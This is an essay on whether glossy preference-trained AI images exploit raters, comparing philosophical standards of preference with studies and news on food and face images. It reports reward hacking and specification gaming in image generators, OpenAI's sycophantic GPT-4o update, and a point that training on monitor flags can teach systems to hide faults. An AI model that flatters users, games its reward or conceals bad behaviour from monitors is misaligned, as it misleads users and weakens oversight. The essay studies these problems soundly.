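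Thirteen of the designers also explained their choices on 106 pairs that had split the group almost evenly. Some liked calm screens with few options, while others wanted more on view. Some found light, neutral colours trustworthy, while others thought dark or saturated palettes looked more expensive. When two screens were equally readable, designers often chose the more polished one, calling it more "modern" or "professional". Although these were app screens rather than portraits, a developer who hires designers to counteract a taste for polish may find that they share it.

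### Experts and ordinary viewers on the same pictures

*Dual-pathway processing of AI-generated Chinese ink painting* (Qin, Chai and Zhong, 2026) comes closest to a direct comparison. The researchers showed ink paintings to 60 professional artists and 60 other people, who didn't know which were traditional works, which were digital works by people, and which came from a version of Stable Diffusion. The two groups gave similar scores for expressiveness but differed considerably over cultural authenticity. The researchers had predicted that artists would find the generated works less authentic, because artists know how brush, ink and paper behave in a tradition that prizes the painter's gesture.

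Artists are better placed to judge whether a painting follows a tradition, because that is partly a matter of fact. Their training made little difference to their judgments of how expressive a painting feels, which depend less on factual knowledge. The dentists who rated generated smiles also shared laypeople's taste, despite their specialist knowledge.

Training doesn't remove every bias either. In the blog test, readers who called themselves art experts identified 66.9 percent of the pictures correctly, compared with 59.0 percent for readers unfamiliar with art. But the experts were just as inclined as everyone else to believe a human had made their favourite.

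No one seems to have published an experiment in which professionals and ordinary raters choose between glossy and plain versions of the same generated portrait. Such an experiment would be cheap, but until someone runs it, any claim that trained viewers would reject the glossy look rests on anecdote.

### Why should anyone care what good critics like?

Even if the professionals did agree on the plain portrait, a customer who likes her glossy birthday card might reasonably ask why that should matter to her. The philosopher Jerrold Levinson raised this problem for Hume in *Hume's Standard of Taste: The Real Problem* (2002), asking why a person who isn't an ideal critic, and is happy with what she enjoys, should care what ideal critics like.

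Levinson begins with masterpieces, works that have rewarded people across generations and cultures. His ideal critics are people who reliably recognise and appreciate such works. Like Mill's judges, they also know lesser pleasures and wouldn't go back to them. When these critics recommend something new, their approval is evidence that it can offer a viewer an experience more worth having than the one she enjoys now. This gives her a reason to care about their recommendations that doesn't depend on deference or snobbery.

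This is a good reason for the customer to look at the plain card again, but a weaker reason for a developer to record that she preferred it. She may need years of practice to get what the critics get from it, and her grandmother may look at the card for a minute. Levinson's argument also depends on critics who have proved themselves on works that lasted, and no generated poster is old enough to be such a work. Zhu and colleagues chose their designers for professional experience, which is reasonable but doesn't show that they have those critics' ability.

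Levinson himself also worried, in *Artistic Worth and Personal Taste* (2010), that if everyone tried to like what ideal critics like, people might lose what is distinctive in their own taste. Preference training would make this worse, because it would magnify the preferences of a small majority of designers, just as it does with ordinary raters, and one house style would replace another.

### The adviser who knows everything

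Railton's standard avoids part of Levinson's question, because the adviser is a version of the viewer herself. David Sobel and Connie Rosati doubted that such an adviser could exist or that anyone would have to listen to her.

In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), Sobel argued that an adviser can't judge between different lives from a list of facts alone, because she must also know what each life is like from the inside. But living one life changes how the next one feels, so a person who has tried many ways of life can't know at first hand what it is like to have known only one. She might forget each life before starting the next and recover all her memories at the end. Sobel doubted that this would help, since she would still have to make sense of all those experiences at once, from a point of view unlike any she had while living them.

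Rosati made a related objection in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995). Taking in so much information could change a person's character, and the actual person might see no reason to accept the wishes of someone so different as a guide to her own good.

Something similar can happen with pictures on a small scale. An adviser who has seen a million generated portraits can no longer experience one as new. She may find the golden light tedious, while the rater enjoys it partly for its novelty. The adviser's boredom comes from knowing more, but it doesn't reveal a defect that the rater missed.

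Railton can reply that the adviser is supposed to say what she would want for someone with the rater's limited experience, not what she would choose for herself, and that she can allow for the pleasure of novelty. This helps with Rosati's objection, because a considerate stranger can still give good advice. It helps less with Sobel's, because the adviser would have to remember accurately what it was like not to be bored.

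A more modest reply gives up on full information. A choice between two portraits usually depends on a few facts, such as what the picture is for, whether the guitar's strings are slack and whether the generator gives every face the same light. Learning these facts wouldn't turn the rater into someone else, so she can hear them and choose again without any imaginary adviser. Someone still has to decide which facts to mention, and the labelling experiments show that even a true one can prejudice people. That person could fairly ask whether each fact is relevant to what the rater wanted and whether it distinguishes one picture from the other. Slack strings pass both tests if the picture is meant for a guitar lesson and only one of the two has them, while a label that applies equally to both pictures fails the second test.

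Trained viewers are still useful under this narrower standard because they notice things that other people miss. A designer who thinks a picture has a flaw can point it out, and the rater can check for herself, much as the tasters' friends could look in the cask. If she sees the slack strings and changes her vote, the designer has corrected a mistake. But if the designer complains that the light is sugary, and the rater has looked at the light and likes it, they have different tastes, and on the present evidence another designer might well side with the rater.

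## Does the designer's intent settle it?

Under the test of designer intent, a glossy portrait is a hack if it isn't the kind of picture the system's makers wanted, even if raters enjoy it and would keep enjoying it. A developer can therefore reject the portrait without claiming that the people who liked it made a mistake.

The test draws on specification gaming, which Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind defined in 2020 as behaviour that satisfies the literal objective without achieving the intended outcome. In one of their examples, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one, and rewarded it according to the height of the red block's underside. The arm turned the red block over, which raised the underside without putting the block on the blue one.

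In preference training, an image generator's literal objective is a high score from the reward model. Under the designer-intent test, the true reward is whatever the designers hoped a high score would bring.

In the block example, nobody misjudged anything, since the underside really was higher. Similarly, a rater can correctly report that she prefers the glossy portrait, and the developer can still say that the training was meant to produce something else. They needn't argue about taste, because the developer is judging whether the project worked.

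### A generator built to avoid the AI look

Krea made FLUX.1 Krea, released in July 2025, with Black Forest Labs, the company behind the FLUX generators. The project treated the glossy look as a fault, whatever raters thought of it. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]* describes the aim as more realistic and diverse images without oversaturated textures, and calls the model "opinionated".

One of Krea's two complaints about the usual way of training for beauty was about the scorers. According to *BFL & Krea Release Major Open-Source Image Model Focused on Ultra-Realistic Details*, a vendor's summary of Krea's own account, the team found that a scorer developers often use to select training pictures strongly favoured images of women, blurred backgrounds, soft textures and brightness.

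Krea's other complaint was that averaging many people's tastes gives a result that satisfies none of them, though it thought collecting many people's judgments was useful for lettering or anatomy, where a picture can be right or wrong. Suppose one user rates fashion photography 9 out of 10 and minimalist drawing 3, while another rates them 3 and 9. Both give 7 to a style somewhere in between. The averages are 6, 6 and 7, so a generator that has to use one style for everyone scores best with the compromise, although each user rates another style 9.

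By the same arithmetic, a generator that makes only fashion photography lowers the average to 6 and leaves the second user worse off. Serving only one taste makes sense mainly if she can use another generator built for people like her.

The team started from a version of FLUX that had not had much further training and still produced varied images. They first trained it on hand-picked pictures that met their own aesthetic standards, along with some images from an earlier Krea model. They then trained it on human preferences, but chose to use those of annotators who knew the model's strengths and weaknesses and judged images with a clear artistic direction in mind.

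Black Forest Labs says that FLUX.1 Krea did better than earlier open models in human preference assessments and as well as FLUX1.1 [pro], one of its own closed models. The announcement gives no figures and doesn't describe the judges or their task. If the claim is right, the judges didn't mark the generator down much for its plainer surfaces, which fits the evidence that people only mildly prefer strong colour. They may also have liked the plainer surfaces, or liked something else about the pictures enough to make up for them.

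FLUX.1 Krea isn't a clear case of designers overruling the public, because its makers report that the public liked the result. But their reason for avoiding gloss didn't depend on winning those comparisons. By their standard, a portrait with waxy skin would have been a failure even if the judges had preferred it.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that it soon withdrew even though users seemed to like it. The update flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the training had included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the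 update because the small group of users who had tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later and afterwards called the release "the wrong call". Its published guidelines already discouraged flattery, so it didn't have to invent an intention to justify the reversal. It also feared for users' mental health, which gave it a reason to act beyond its own intentions. Developers of image models have no comparable reason to act against gloss.

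### When the user asks for an ugly picture

The person who types a prompt also has an intention, and training for general appeal can interfere with it. In *Aesthetic Alignment Risks Assimilation*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a prompt asks for a picture that most people would call bad. Artists sometimes want such pictures for satire or protest, or to break with accepted taste. Guo and colleagues cite Matisse's *Luxe, Calme et Volupté*, an early Fauvist painting with deliberately unnatural colour. HPSv3, the reward model from Ma and colleagues, scored it 1.73, while polished generated images typically score around 15.

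The researchers took 300 captions of ordinary photographs and had a language model, Qwen3-VL, rewrite each one to ask for two to four "faults", such as blur, clashing colour or a gloomy mood. Each image generator made one image from the ordinary caption and another from the rewritten prompt. The same model then judged which image fitted the rewritten prompt better, and it counted as a success if the image made from that prompt won, even by a small margin.

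| Generator | What its developers trained it towards | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana | Closed Google model | 99% |
| FLUX.1 Krea | Its makers' own taste | 78% |
| PrefFlux, based on FLUX.1-dev | Following complex prompts | 60% |
| FLUX.1-dev | Starting point for PrefFlux and DanceFlux | 56% |
| DanceFlux, based on FLUX.1-dev | HPSv2.1 scores and a match with the text | 36% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | Comparison model for Playground 2.5 | 72% |
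| Playground 2.5 | General aesthetic appeal | 58% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Starting point for the two versions below | 71% |
| The same, trained on GenEval | Following prompts | 72% |
| The same, trained on PickScore | PickScore's estimate of preference | 69% |

DanceFlux did worst. In nearly two-thirds of cases, its image for the rewritten prompt was no closer to the request than its image for the ordinary caption. To test whether it just needed a better starting point, the researchers gave it the same prompts along with rough images that Nano Banana had successfully made. DanceFlux cleaned them up, raising their HPSv3 scores by 3.13 on average, compared with 2.18 for FLUX.1 Krea.

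The damage varied a lot between generators. Stable Diffusion 3.5 dropped only two points after training on PickScore, which could be chance. FLUX.1 Krea did best in its family even though its makers had trained it on preferences. Guo and colleagues suggest that it kept more variety because it started from a rawer model, or because its makers hadn't aimed at everybody's taste, but their comparison can't separate these explanations.

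The researchers gave reward models the same kind of choice, and HPSv3 picked the image that fitted the rewritten prompt in only 38 percent of pairs. BLIP, an older model that checks only whether an image matches a text, picked it in 97 percent, so the prompts weren't too obscure to follow. PickScore picked it in 85 percent, which again suggests that the problem is much more severe in some reward models than in others.

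In a 2026 position paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, Guo, Qian and colleagues highlight a test with faces. They had Nano Banana generate a happy face, then edit it to look angry, frightened or sad without changing anything else. When the prompt was for an angry face, HPSv3 scored the happy face higher than the angry one in 81 percent of cases. The figure was 68 percent for fear and 56 percent for sadness. HPSv2, from the same series, scored the happy face above the angry one in only 30 percent of cases.

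A language model supplied most of the ground truth. The exception was the faces, where the right answer was whichever face Nano Banana had edited to show the requested emotion. To check the language model, the researchers had 18 people label a total of 40 images. It agreed with them 92 percent of the time when ties were excluded, and 85 percent under the rule used for the success rates above. The check is least informative about gloomy pictures, because the researchers had removed images that might upset people. Random mistakes by the language model would tend to shrink the differences between generators rather than create them. A quirk that affected both the prompts and the judgments is harder to rule out, because the same model produced both.

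Nobody had wanted these pictures, either. The language model wrote the prompts from captions and randomly chosen faults, so the experiment measured how well generators follow unusual instructions, not how often real users get something more polished than they hoped for or how many of them mind.

In *AutoRubric-T2I*, Kao, Huo and colleagues (2026) describe a failure with a more ordinary prompt for a conical chef's hat hidden behind a spherical snowball. After 500 steps of training on HPSv3, the generator added a person who wasn't in the prompt, and HPSv3 still gave the picture a high score. This is one illustrated example, so it doesn't show how often the failure occurs. But Kao and colleagues also report that standard reward models often put too much weight on bright light, high contrast, sharp detail and compositions centred on people.

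Their alternative scores images against written rules. A vision-language model estimates the probability that an image satisfies each rule, and the reward is a weighted sum of those probabilities. Suppose one rule requires the hat to be behind the snowball and has a weight of 2, while another requires attractive lighting and has a weight of 1. A plain but accurate picture with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 scores 2 × 0.9 + 0.5 = 2.3. A pretty but inaccurate one with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.95 scores 2 × 0.2 + 0.95 = 1.35.

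If the weights were 0.5 and 2 instead, the accurate picture would get 1.45 and the pretty one 2.0. The weights matter a great deal, so Kao and colleagues set them by finding which rules best predict people's choices in 256 pairs of images. A written list of rules lets a developer see what the reward favours and delete any rule she dislikes. But if raters chose pictures for their lighting, a rule about lighting would get a large weight. Unless the developer edits the list, it reflects the raters' taste rather than her intentions or the user's.

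### Whose intent, and when did they have it?

The designer's intent is a reasonable test of whether a project went to plan, but a poor test of whether the pictures take advantage of people, because a company can do that on purpose. By that test, if a company wants glossy portraits because they sell and its generator makes them, nothing has been hacked. The same waxy portrait would be a failure from FLUX.1 Krea but a success from a rival that advertises flawless skin. Yet an advertiser who brightens every picture because she knows people tend to pick the more vivid of two is intentionally exploiting a quirk of perception.

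Guo and colleagues argue that developers may exclude unpopular images to protect their reputation, avoid legal trouble or help their marketing, and so leave users no way to reject the developers' chosen aesthetic. Their experiments show how generators and reward models behave, but they can't establish why developers built them that way.

An example from Guo and colleagues shows the difficulty with the intent test. They prompted five generators for an anti-war picture showing the horror of war. DanceFlux produced a clean image with a warm feeling, which scored 15.0 on HPSv3, higher than the other four images (11.7 to 13.9). Guo and colleagues call such results a form of censorship, although they accept that this probably wasn't the original intent. Under this test, the image counts as a hack if nobody intended it, but not if a company deliberately set out to soften anti-war pictures, even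 though the user would then have more to complain about.

Often the designer has no clear intention. A team may ask raters for "aesthetic" images without having thought about pores or blurred backgrounds, but its instructions still affect the result. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) reports that preference training makes faces more attractive and less varied, and shifts them towards younger, female and lighter-skinned faces. It also reports that the wording of the instructions measurably changes the bias recorded in people's preferences. A developer who never thought about attractive faces may therefore have influenced how often raters choose them.

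A system's designers can also want different things. At OpenAI, some testers had doubts about the flattering update while others saw good results from users. Until the company decided, neither group's view was plainly "the designer's intent". An image company's researchers might want variety while its sales staff want the pictures that win most comparisons. If the company's final decision settles the matter, then the release of the flattering update was intended, at least until OpenAI changed its mind.

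Judging by the designer's intent lets makers invent an intention afterwards. Black Forest Labs now calls oversaturated textures a known issue in text-to-image generation, but we can't infer from this how its staff regarded them when they released FLUX.1-dev the year before. A company can claim that it intended a glossy look or that it never wanted one, depending on whether customers still like it.

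Writing the aims down beforehand helps if they are specific. "High visual quality" rules out very little. People could check images against a rule that skin should show pores when the prompt asks for a documentary photograph. Someone also has to check whether the aims are met. OpenAI's written guidelines discouraged flattery, but none of the tests it used to decide on releases measured it.

An intention that designers form after seeing the images can still be sincere. Designers often discover what they want by seeing what they don't like, and a team may notice waxy skin only after looking at a thousand portraits. It is fair to believe them if they keep to the new standard even when they lose votes or customers because of it.

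Krea's team also expressed much of its intent by having annotators choose between images, as raters do. Suppose the annotators set out to avoid the AI look but kept picking the more vivid of two images shown side by side. Someone would then have to decide whether their aim or their choices reflected the real intention, which is the same problem the test was supposed to solve for ordinary raters.

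### Is the prompt a better anchor?

Judging an image against the user's prompt avoids some of this trouble. The user writes the prompt before the image exists, so nobody can adjust it to suit the result, and other people can compare the two. If she asks for an angry face, a smiling one is wrong however many raters prefer smiles. If she asks for something rough, a glossy image is wrong even if the designer wants gloss because it sells.

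In *Krea 2 Technical Report*, Lee, Millon and colleagues take a similar view of a later Krea generator. They call aesthetic rewards inherently subjective, but say they can check whether an image matches what the user asked for. During training, they break each prompt into separate requirements and test the image against each one.

But a prompt is also a literal objective, and a generator can satisfy it without producing what the user wanted. If the chef's hat is completely hidden behind the snowball, a picture of a snowball alone fits the wording, though it would probably disappoint the user. Lee and colleagues found that training only for aesthetics and prompt-following could lead to extra fingers and malformed limbs. They added a reward to catch such errors, as the Janus-Pro researchers did. Users shouldn't have to ask for the right number of fingers, so even a strict reading of the prompt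 has to include some unstated requirements.

The prompt leaves most of the glossy look unspecified. Krea divides a request into what the image contains and how it looks, and considers most generators very good at the first part. "A woman waiting for a bus" specifies the content but almost nothing about the look. The woman could have visible pores or not, and the street behind her could be sharp or blurred. Some of Kirstain and colleagues' users may have had a particular light or colour in mind but left it out of the prompt.

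Krea 2 uses a language model to expand short prompts into detailed descriptions before generating an image. Lee and colleagues say they don't want to impose a house style, but they gave the language model extra examples of rich, artistic imagery and nudged it towards photographic detail for prompts that seemed to call for realism. They also found that the language model could settle into one safe style that earned high rewards, so they added a reward for variety among the images for a prompt. Variety quickly fell when that reward had too little weight. These are sensible choices, but the designers made them, so their intent still decides much of what the user left unsaid.

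Users could make more of these choices themselves. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the flattering update, accepts that no single default can suit all 500 million people who use ChatGPT each week. Guo and colleagues want to let users control how strongly general preferences shape their images. Li (2026), in *We Built a Salon, We Called It Alignment*, compares preference-trained generators with the Salon, the official Paris art exhibition of the 1860s, and argues that the remedy is constraints supplied by people rather than a better reward.

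These proposals suit an illustrator who knows what she wants. Someone making a birthday card may not realise that the blurred background was a choice, or may not know how to describe the alternative. The app could show this person a glossy version and a plain one and let them pick. But they would be choosing quickly between two pictures side by side, so their choice would be open to the same doubts as any other stated preference.

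A user can also prefer an image that ignores her prompt. Suppose she asks for a blurred, gloomy picture of her street, gets a bright one and likes it better. The generator has failed by the standard of the prompt. Depending on what she was doing, she may have discovered that she wanted something else, or she may have been won over by a pretty picture that is no use to her. If she needed the picture for a poster about air pollution, she has good reason to insist on what she asked for. If she was only playing with the app, she may be glad that it ignored her prompt.

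## Where do the three tests disagree?

The table below applies the three tests to the same six images. An image "passes" a test if a preference for it counts in its favour under that test, and "fails" otherwise.

The informed-rater column assumes that raters learn the relevant facts and that trained viewers can point out flaws, but that raters still judge by their own taste, not an expert's. The designer-intent column assumes that the makers want attractive pictures that fit the prompt, which is roughly what developers tell raters to look for.

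| Image | Reflective endorsement | Informed raters | Designer intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image from late in training with collapsed colours | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Holiday landscape with slightly raised colour | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Smooth-skinned portrait when the prompt asked for a documentary photograph | Depends on why the rater chose it | Fails | Fails |
| Generated dish on a restaurant menu | Fails if the diner expects what the picture shows and won't get it | Fails on the same condition | Passes |
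| Idealised synthetic face in an advertisement | Depends on what the advertisement sells | Depends on what the advertisement sells | Passes |
| Candy-coloured fantasy scene that the user asked for | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The tests agree about the collapsed image, the landscape and the fantasy scene. The portrait, the dish and the advertisement remain contested.

### The three settled cases

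The collapsed image is the kind that FLUX.1-dev produced late in training on HPSv2. There is no sign that people liked it, so reflection or better information would have no preference to change. Its makers didn't want it either. It is a clear case of reward hacking but not a perceptual exploit, because its high score came from the reward model's errors, not from a quirk of human perception.

Suppose someone generates a beach landscape for her living room and picks the version with the bluer sea. Learning that most people prefer a little extra colour probably wouldn't change her mind, since de Ridder's participants liked such pictures even while rating them somewhat unnatural. The verdict could change if a hotel put the picture on its booking page, because guests might think the real sea is that blue.

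The user who asked for a candy-coloured castle has no false belief about castles, and she wanted the colour. A critic might call it sugary, but that would reflect a difference in taste rather than a fact she had missed.

### The documentary portrait

Suppose a user asks for a documentary photograph of an old fisherman and gets a face with no pores and hardly any lines. The makers wanted pictures that fit the prompt, and this one doesn't. A rater who knows what documentary photographs usually look like would see that too. Reflective endorsement depends on why the rater preferred the picture. If she thought the smooth face was more faithful, she would take back her vote, but if she simply found it pleasant, she might stand by it.

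The best argument against the portrait is that the user said what she wanted. Weathered skin is much of what such a portrait could show about a life at sea, and the generator removed it.

In the portrait's defence, the fisherman doesn't exist, so no picture of him can be more accurate than another. "Documentary" may refer only to a style, and someone could want its framing and natural light with a kinder face. This defence is good if the user is choosing a picture for herself, but much weaker if a hired rater is choosing for her, because the rater's pleasure in the face is poor evidence of what the user meant. The dispute therefore depends partly on whether the developer asked raters which picture they liked or which one better matched the prompt.

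### The dish on the menu

In the summer of 2026, generated pictures of food on menus and restaurant signs drew ridicule. CNN interviewed Adaeze Onejeme, who noticed pictures with a too-perfect, almost rubbery look at a night market in Hollywood. She bought her fries and lemonade from stalls that advertised the old way, and complained that with such pictures you don't know what you'll get. A reporter photographed a deli's picture of shrimp scampi in which the shrimp were closed rings.

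 Julia Damphouse, who photographed a restaurant billboard in Berlin, said that generated food often looks "a bit shiny and strange".

Shine and strong colour were part of what put these people off, so polish doesn't always please. They aren't a fair sample, because people share the worst pictures they find, but experiments support some of the complaints.

The psychologist Alexander Diel and his colleagues studied this unease in a 2025 paper in the journal *Appetite*. They were interested in pictures that are almost realistic, according to PetaPixel's *AI-Generated Food Images Can Make People Feel Uncomfortable* (2025). CNN reported that viewers found slightly imperfect AI-generated food images more uncanny and less pleasant than either plainly unrealistic or highly realistic ones. This resembles the "uncanny valley", the roboticist Masahiro Mori's name for the eerie feeling that nearly human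 figures can cause.

Diel suggests that people may react to small faults as possible signs that food is unsafe, or may be wary of unfamiliar food. Difficulty recognising the food could also contribute, since *Can you eat it?* links this difficulty to liking food less. The *Appetite* study can't distinguish between these explanations, and the team's later paper, *AI-generated food stimuli match real counterparts in perceived healthiness and calorie content*, acknowledges that the earlier study didn't properly pair generated pictures with real ones.

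The later experiment used 60 matched pairs and 87 participants. On 100-point scales, the generated food scored about 11 points lower for realism but only 3 points lower for willingness to eat. In 14 pairs, people rated the generated version as more realistic than the photograph, and in 11 of those they were also more willing to eat it. Of the other 46 generated pictures, 40 scored lower than their matching photographs for willingness to eat. The researchers didn't vary realism independently, so they can't show that realism caused the difference in willingness to eat.

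*Assessing the visual appeal of real/AI-generated food images* (Califano and Spence, 2024) reports an earlier experiment in which people found AI-generated pictures of food more appetising than photographs, provided they weren't told which were which. DALL-E 3 was used to recreate 15 photographs of food, and in November 2023, 297 people in Britain rated how appetising all 30 pictures looked on a nine-point scale. One group saw no labels, another saw correct labels, and a third saw swapped labels.

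In the researchers' statistical model, generated versions of unprocessed foods such as apples and carrots scored 0.33 points higher than the photographs when the images had no labels, and 0.71 higher when the labels were false. With correct labels, the photographs scored 0.14 higher, which was not a reliable difference. Correct labels closed the gap mainly by raising the photographs' scores. So the appeal of the generated food depended partly on what people believed about it and partly on the pictures themselves. Califano and Spence noticed that some of the generated pictures were glossier and more warmly and evenly lit than the originals.

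They also noticed that the generated plate of fries had more fries on it. This matters little in an experiment, but a customer ordering from a menu may be paying for the extra fries.

Some restaurant owners say generated pictures bring in customers. In the L.A. Times' *Freaked out by ‘AI slop menus’?* (2026), Paul Milan, who co-owns a burrito restaurant in Hollywood, says many more customers came in the week he put up a generated sign, which he thinks looked "more bright and shiny". But any new sign might have drawn people in. Gazetteer SF's *Server farm to table* cites a DoorDash study in which restaurants with photographs on their menus saw monthly sales rise by up to 44 percent, so a good photograph might have done as well.

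An order doesn't prove that a customer liked the picture. International Business Times' *AI-Generated Food Images Spoil Appetites As Restaurants Turn To ChatGPT* describes a nurse in Denver who was disgusted by a pop-up restaurant's AI-generated menu but still ordered chicken from it. She had few other choices for lunch and had eaten there before.

The ugliest food pictures may be the least misleading. The L.A. Times reporter ordered macaroni-and-cheese balls that looked like spiked weapons on the menu and, as expected, got ordinary ones. In Tom's Guide's *This product marketing expert talks AI food photos*, Michael Bortinger, who works for an AI company that analyses food trends, argues that believable pictures are riskier. Someone using a delivery app may expect a burger as big as the one pictured, or rely on the picture to judge whether a dish is safe for an allergy. If preference training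 removed the spikes and rubbery textures but left the extra fries, people would complain less about the pictures but have more reason to be disappointed by the meals.

The picture fails the reflective endorsement and informed-rater tests if a diner chose the dish because of something it shows that the kitchen won't serve. It passes the designer intent test because the generator's makers wanted appetising pictures, and the manager of the Denver restaurant told International Business Times that he had wanted something "eye-catching". The picture met both aims, but that doesn't resolve the complaint of a diner who feels misled.

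The best defence of the picture is that diners don't take it literally. The food photographer Eric Wolfinger told Gazetteer SF that diners accept some mismatch between photo and plate, and the L.A. Times compares generated pictures to the plastic models in some restaurant windows. Advertising law takes this into account. In *Restaurants have been serving up fake food ads for decades* (Sataua, 2026), Rebecca Tushnet, a Harvard law professor, says an unreal image could be deceptive if a reasonable consumer would take it as a claim about the food's composition or quality. An image that only shows the general kind of thing on offer probably isn't deceptive.

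Researchers could test what diners think a picture promises by showing them the sign, asking what they expect to get, and then serving the dish. Labels may not help much. Pennsylvania's new advertising law, which takes effect on December 21, 2026, requires advertisers to disclose AI-generated content to avoid giving consumers a false impression of what they are buying (Mayer Brown, *Pennsylvania Joins California And New York*, 2026). An advertising lawyer quoted in WHYY's *Pa. is taking aim at ‘AI slop’ in advertisements* says it isn't clear what counts as a false impression. The required wording would disclose that AI made or altered the picture, but not the size of the burrito.

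More careful voting during training wouldn't solve this either. A reward model's inputs are a prompt and an image, and neither contains any facts about the kitchen. A picture could be an excellent answer to a request for an image of a burrito and become misleading only when a restaurant hangs it outside.

### The face in the advertisement

An idealised synthetic face passes the designer-intent test if the advertiser wanted a beautiful face. The results of the other two tests depend on the product being advertised. Someone who likes a handbag advertisement may not care that the model doesn't exist. If the advertisement is for skin cream, they may take the flawless skin as evidence that the cream works, and lose interest when they learn the face is synthetic.

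National Law Review's *The Ad Agency's New Helping Hand* similarly distinguishes a synthetic figure that works like a mannequin from one that endorses a product as if from experience. New York has required advertisers to disclose synthetic people since June 2026, and a California law will do so from January 2027. Both laws cover more than false endorsements, though California's applies only to prominent figures.

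The advertiser's best argument is that people can enjoy such a face without being fooled, as Zakreski and colleagues' participants liked generated figures more than photographed ones while rating them less realistic. The best counterargument is that the advertiser wants a sale, and a viewer can't judge a cream by how much she likes a face. But she may not like the face at all, since *Understanding the influence of AI labels on consumer psychology* cites research in which virtual characters with slightly unnatural features made consumers uncomfortable.

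None of the three tests accounts for harm to people other than the viewer. In the preprint by Alvero and colleagues, generated profile pictures seemed to make viewers judge real people more harshly. If advertisements did the same, a viewer could be fully informed and happy with the picture while it harmed someone else.

### What divides the verdicts

Much of the disagreement comes from whether the picture's appeal depends on a false belief, and whether the picture has a purpose beyond being looked at. Neither a false belief nor a further purpose is enough by itself to condemn a picture. The woman with the beach scene might wrongly think it shows a real bay and not mind when she finds out. A candy-coloured castle on a party invitation has a practical purpose, and its bright colours help with that purpose. A picture becomes objectionable when the false belief is about something that matters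 to its purpose, such as the size of a meal or the effect of a cream.

This also explains why the designer-intent test gives a different answer for the menu and the advertisement. The diner wants the lunch she expects, while the restaurant wants to attract her. When these aims conflict, the test favors the restaurant's because it is based on the intentions of the people who made or used the picture.

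Harm to someone other than the rater is a separate matter. A developer who refused to make idealised faces because of their effect on job applicants could still accept that raters really like the faces.

### Can a real preference be exploited?

A real preference can still be exploited, so the glossy look may exploit raters even if raters really like it, as its defenders often argue. A pub that gives away salted peanuts makes its customers thirsty, so they buy more beer. The thirst is real, and the beer satisfies it, but the landlord has still used their thirst to sell them drinks they might not otherwise have wanted.

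Not every use of a preference is exploitation. A baker who makes good cakes profits from people's taste for sugar, and most customers get what they came for. The menu is different because the diner's liking is for a picture, and the restaurant uses it to sell her a meal. She can still like the picture after she has seen her plate, but it is poor evidence about the meal.

The same can happen when a rater votes. Suppose a developer asks a rater which portrait better fits a documentary prompt, and the rater picks the one with smooth skin because she likes the face. Her liking is genuine, but the smooth skin won her vote without making the portrait fit the prompt better. If she liked it because of a quirk of perception, the smooth skin meets the definition of a perceptual exploit.

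The two do exclude each other when a picture's only purpose is to please the person looking at it. If the user who asked for the candy-coloured castle likes it, would go on liking it, and wants nothing else from it, her approval measures exactly what it was meant to measure. Her liking may still have a perceptual cause, but the picture deserves her approval.

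## When may an AI assistant override what raters say they prefer?

A developer who thinks some votes for glossy pictures measure the wrong thing could give raters an AI assistant that helps them judge images, for example by pointing out flaws or writing critiques. She could also override a vote, which means training on a judgment that differs from the rater's stated preference. There are several steps between helping raters and overruling them, and an argument that justifies one may not justify the next.

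### Four ways to interfere with a vote

The mildest way to override a rater's preference is to point out facts. For example, the assistant circles the slack guitar strings in an image, and the rater then votes as she likes. The assistant still influences her vote by choosing which facts to show her. If it circles faults only in glossy pictures, votes will shift towards plain ones even if every circled fault is real.

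The developer takes a little more control from the rater by changing the question or the viewing conditions. For example, the developer might ask which portrait better fits the prompt instead of which one the rater prefers, or show the two portraits on separate days. The rater still answers for herself, but the developer may know beforehand which wording favours the plain portrait, and the rater probably doesn't know there was another wording.

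The developer could also give some votes less weight. Suppose gloss gets 600 votes and plain pictures get 400, and raters cast 300 of the gloss votes and 100 of the plain votes in under two seconds. If each hasty vote counts as half a vote, gloss has 300 + 150 = 450 and plain has 300 + 50 = 350, so the share for gloss falls from 60 to 56 percent. If the developer discards the hasty votes, the result is a tie. Neither method changes anyone's choice, but both give some raters less influence than others.

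Finally, the developer can replace the vote. The rater picks the glossy portrait, and the developer records a vote for the plain one because the assistant scored it higher. Only replacing a vote is strictly an override, though giving it no weight comes close.

This order is based on how much say the rater keeps, not on how much the result changes. A persuasive flag might affect the result more than a small change in weights would.

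### What amplified oversight assumes

In Google DeepMind's 2025 safety plan, Shah and colleagues make a general case for AI help with judging. They see no fundamental barrier to AI systems exceeding human abilities, and they expect people to find such systems hard to supervise. They therefore propose using AI systems to help human overseers. They call this "amplified oversight", and it comes first in their plan for training. Developers would then use the better oversight to improve the model, and work out which tasks need oversight for the model to behave well reliably.

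A developer needs a standard to judge whether oversight is good. Shah and colleagues count a system as misaligned when it knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent, so their standard for misalignment is close to the designer-intent test. Their reason for helping overseers is closer to the informed-rater standard. In their example of a confident wrong answer that survives human scrutiny, the overseer already wants correct answers and only needs to find out that this one is incorrect. Reflective endorsement matters little here because she doesn't have to reconsider why the answer appealed to her.

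Shah and colleagues were writing about severe harms, but their reasoning also supports the assistant that circles slack strings in a picture. It gives less support for overriding a rater who has noticed the smooth skin and likes it, because she hasn't missed anything. The assistant could call her vote wrong only by appealing to what the developer wanted, which is often unclear.

They suggest that developers may want to avoid using a monitor's findings as a training signal, because the system could learn to hide the bad behaviour instead of dropping it. This warning also applies to image generators. If a developer trained a generator to avoid an assistant's flags for malformed hands, pictures that hid the hands in pockets or behind a blur would score well.

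### Counting only the choices that agree

Economists face a similar problem when people choose differently depending on how someone presents the options. Many try to work out what people truly want. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, instead look for what stays constant in people's choices.

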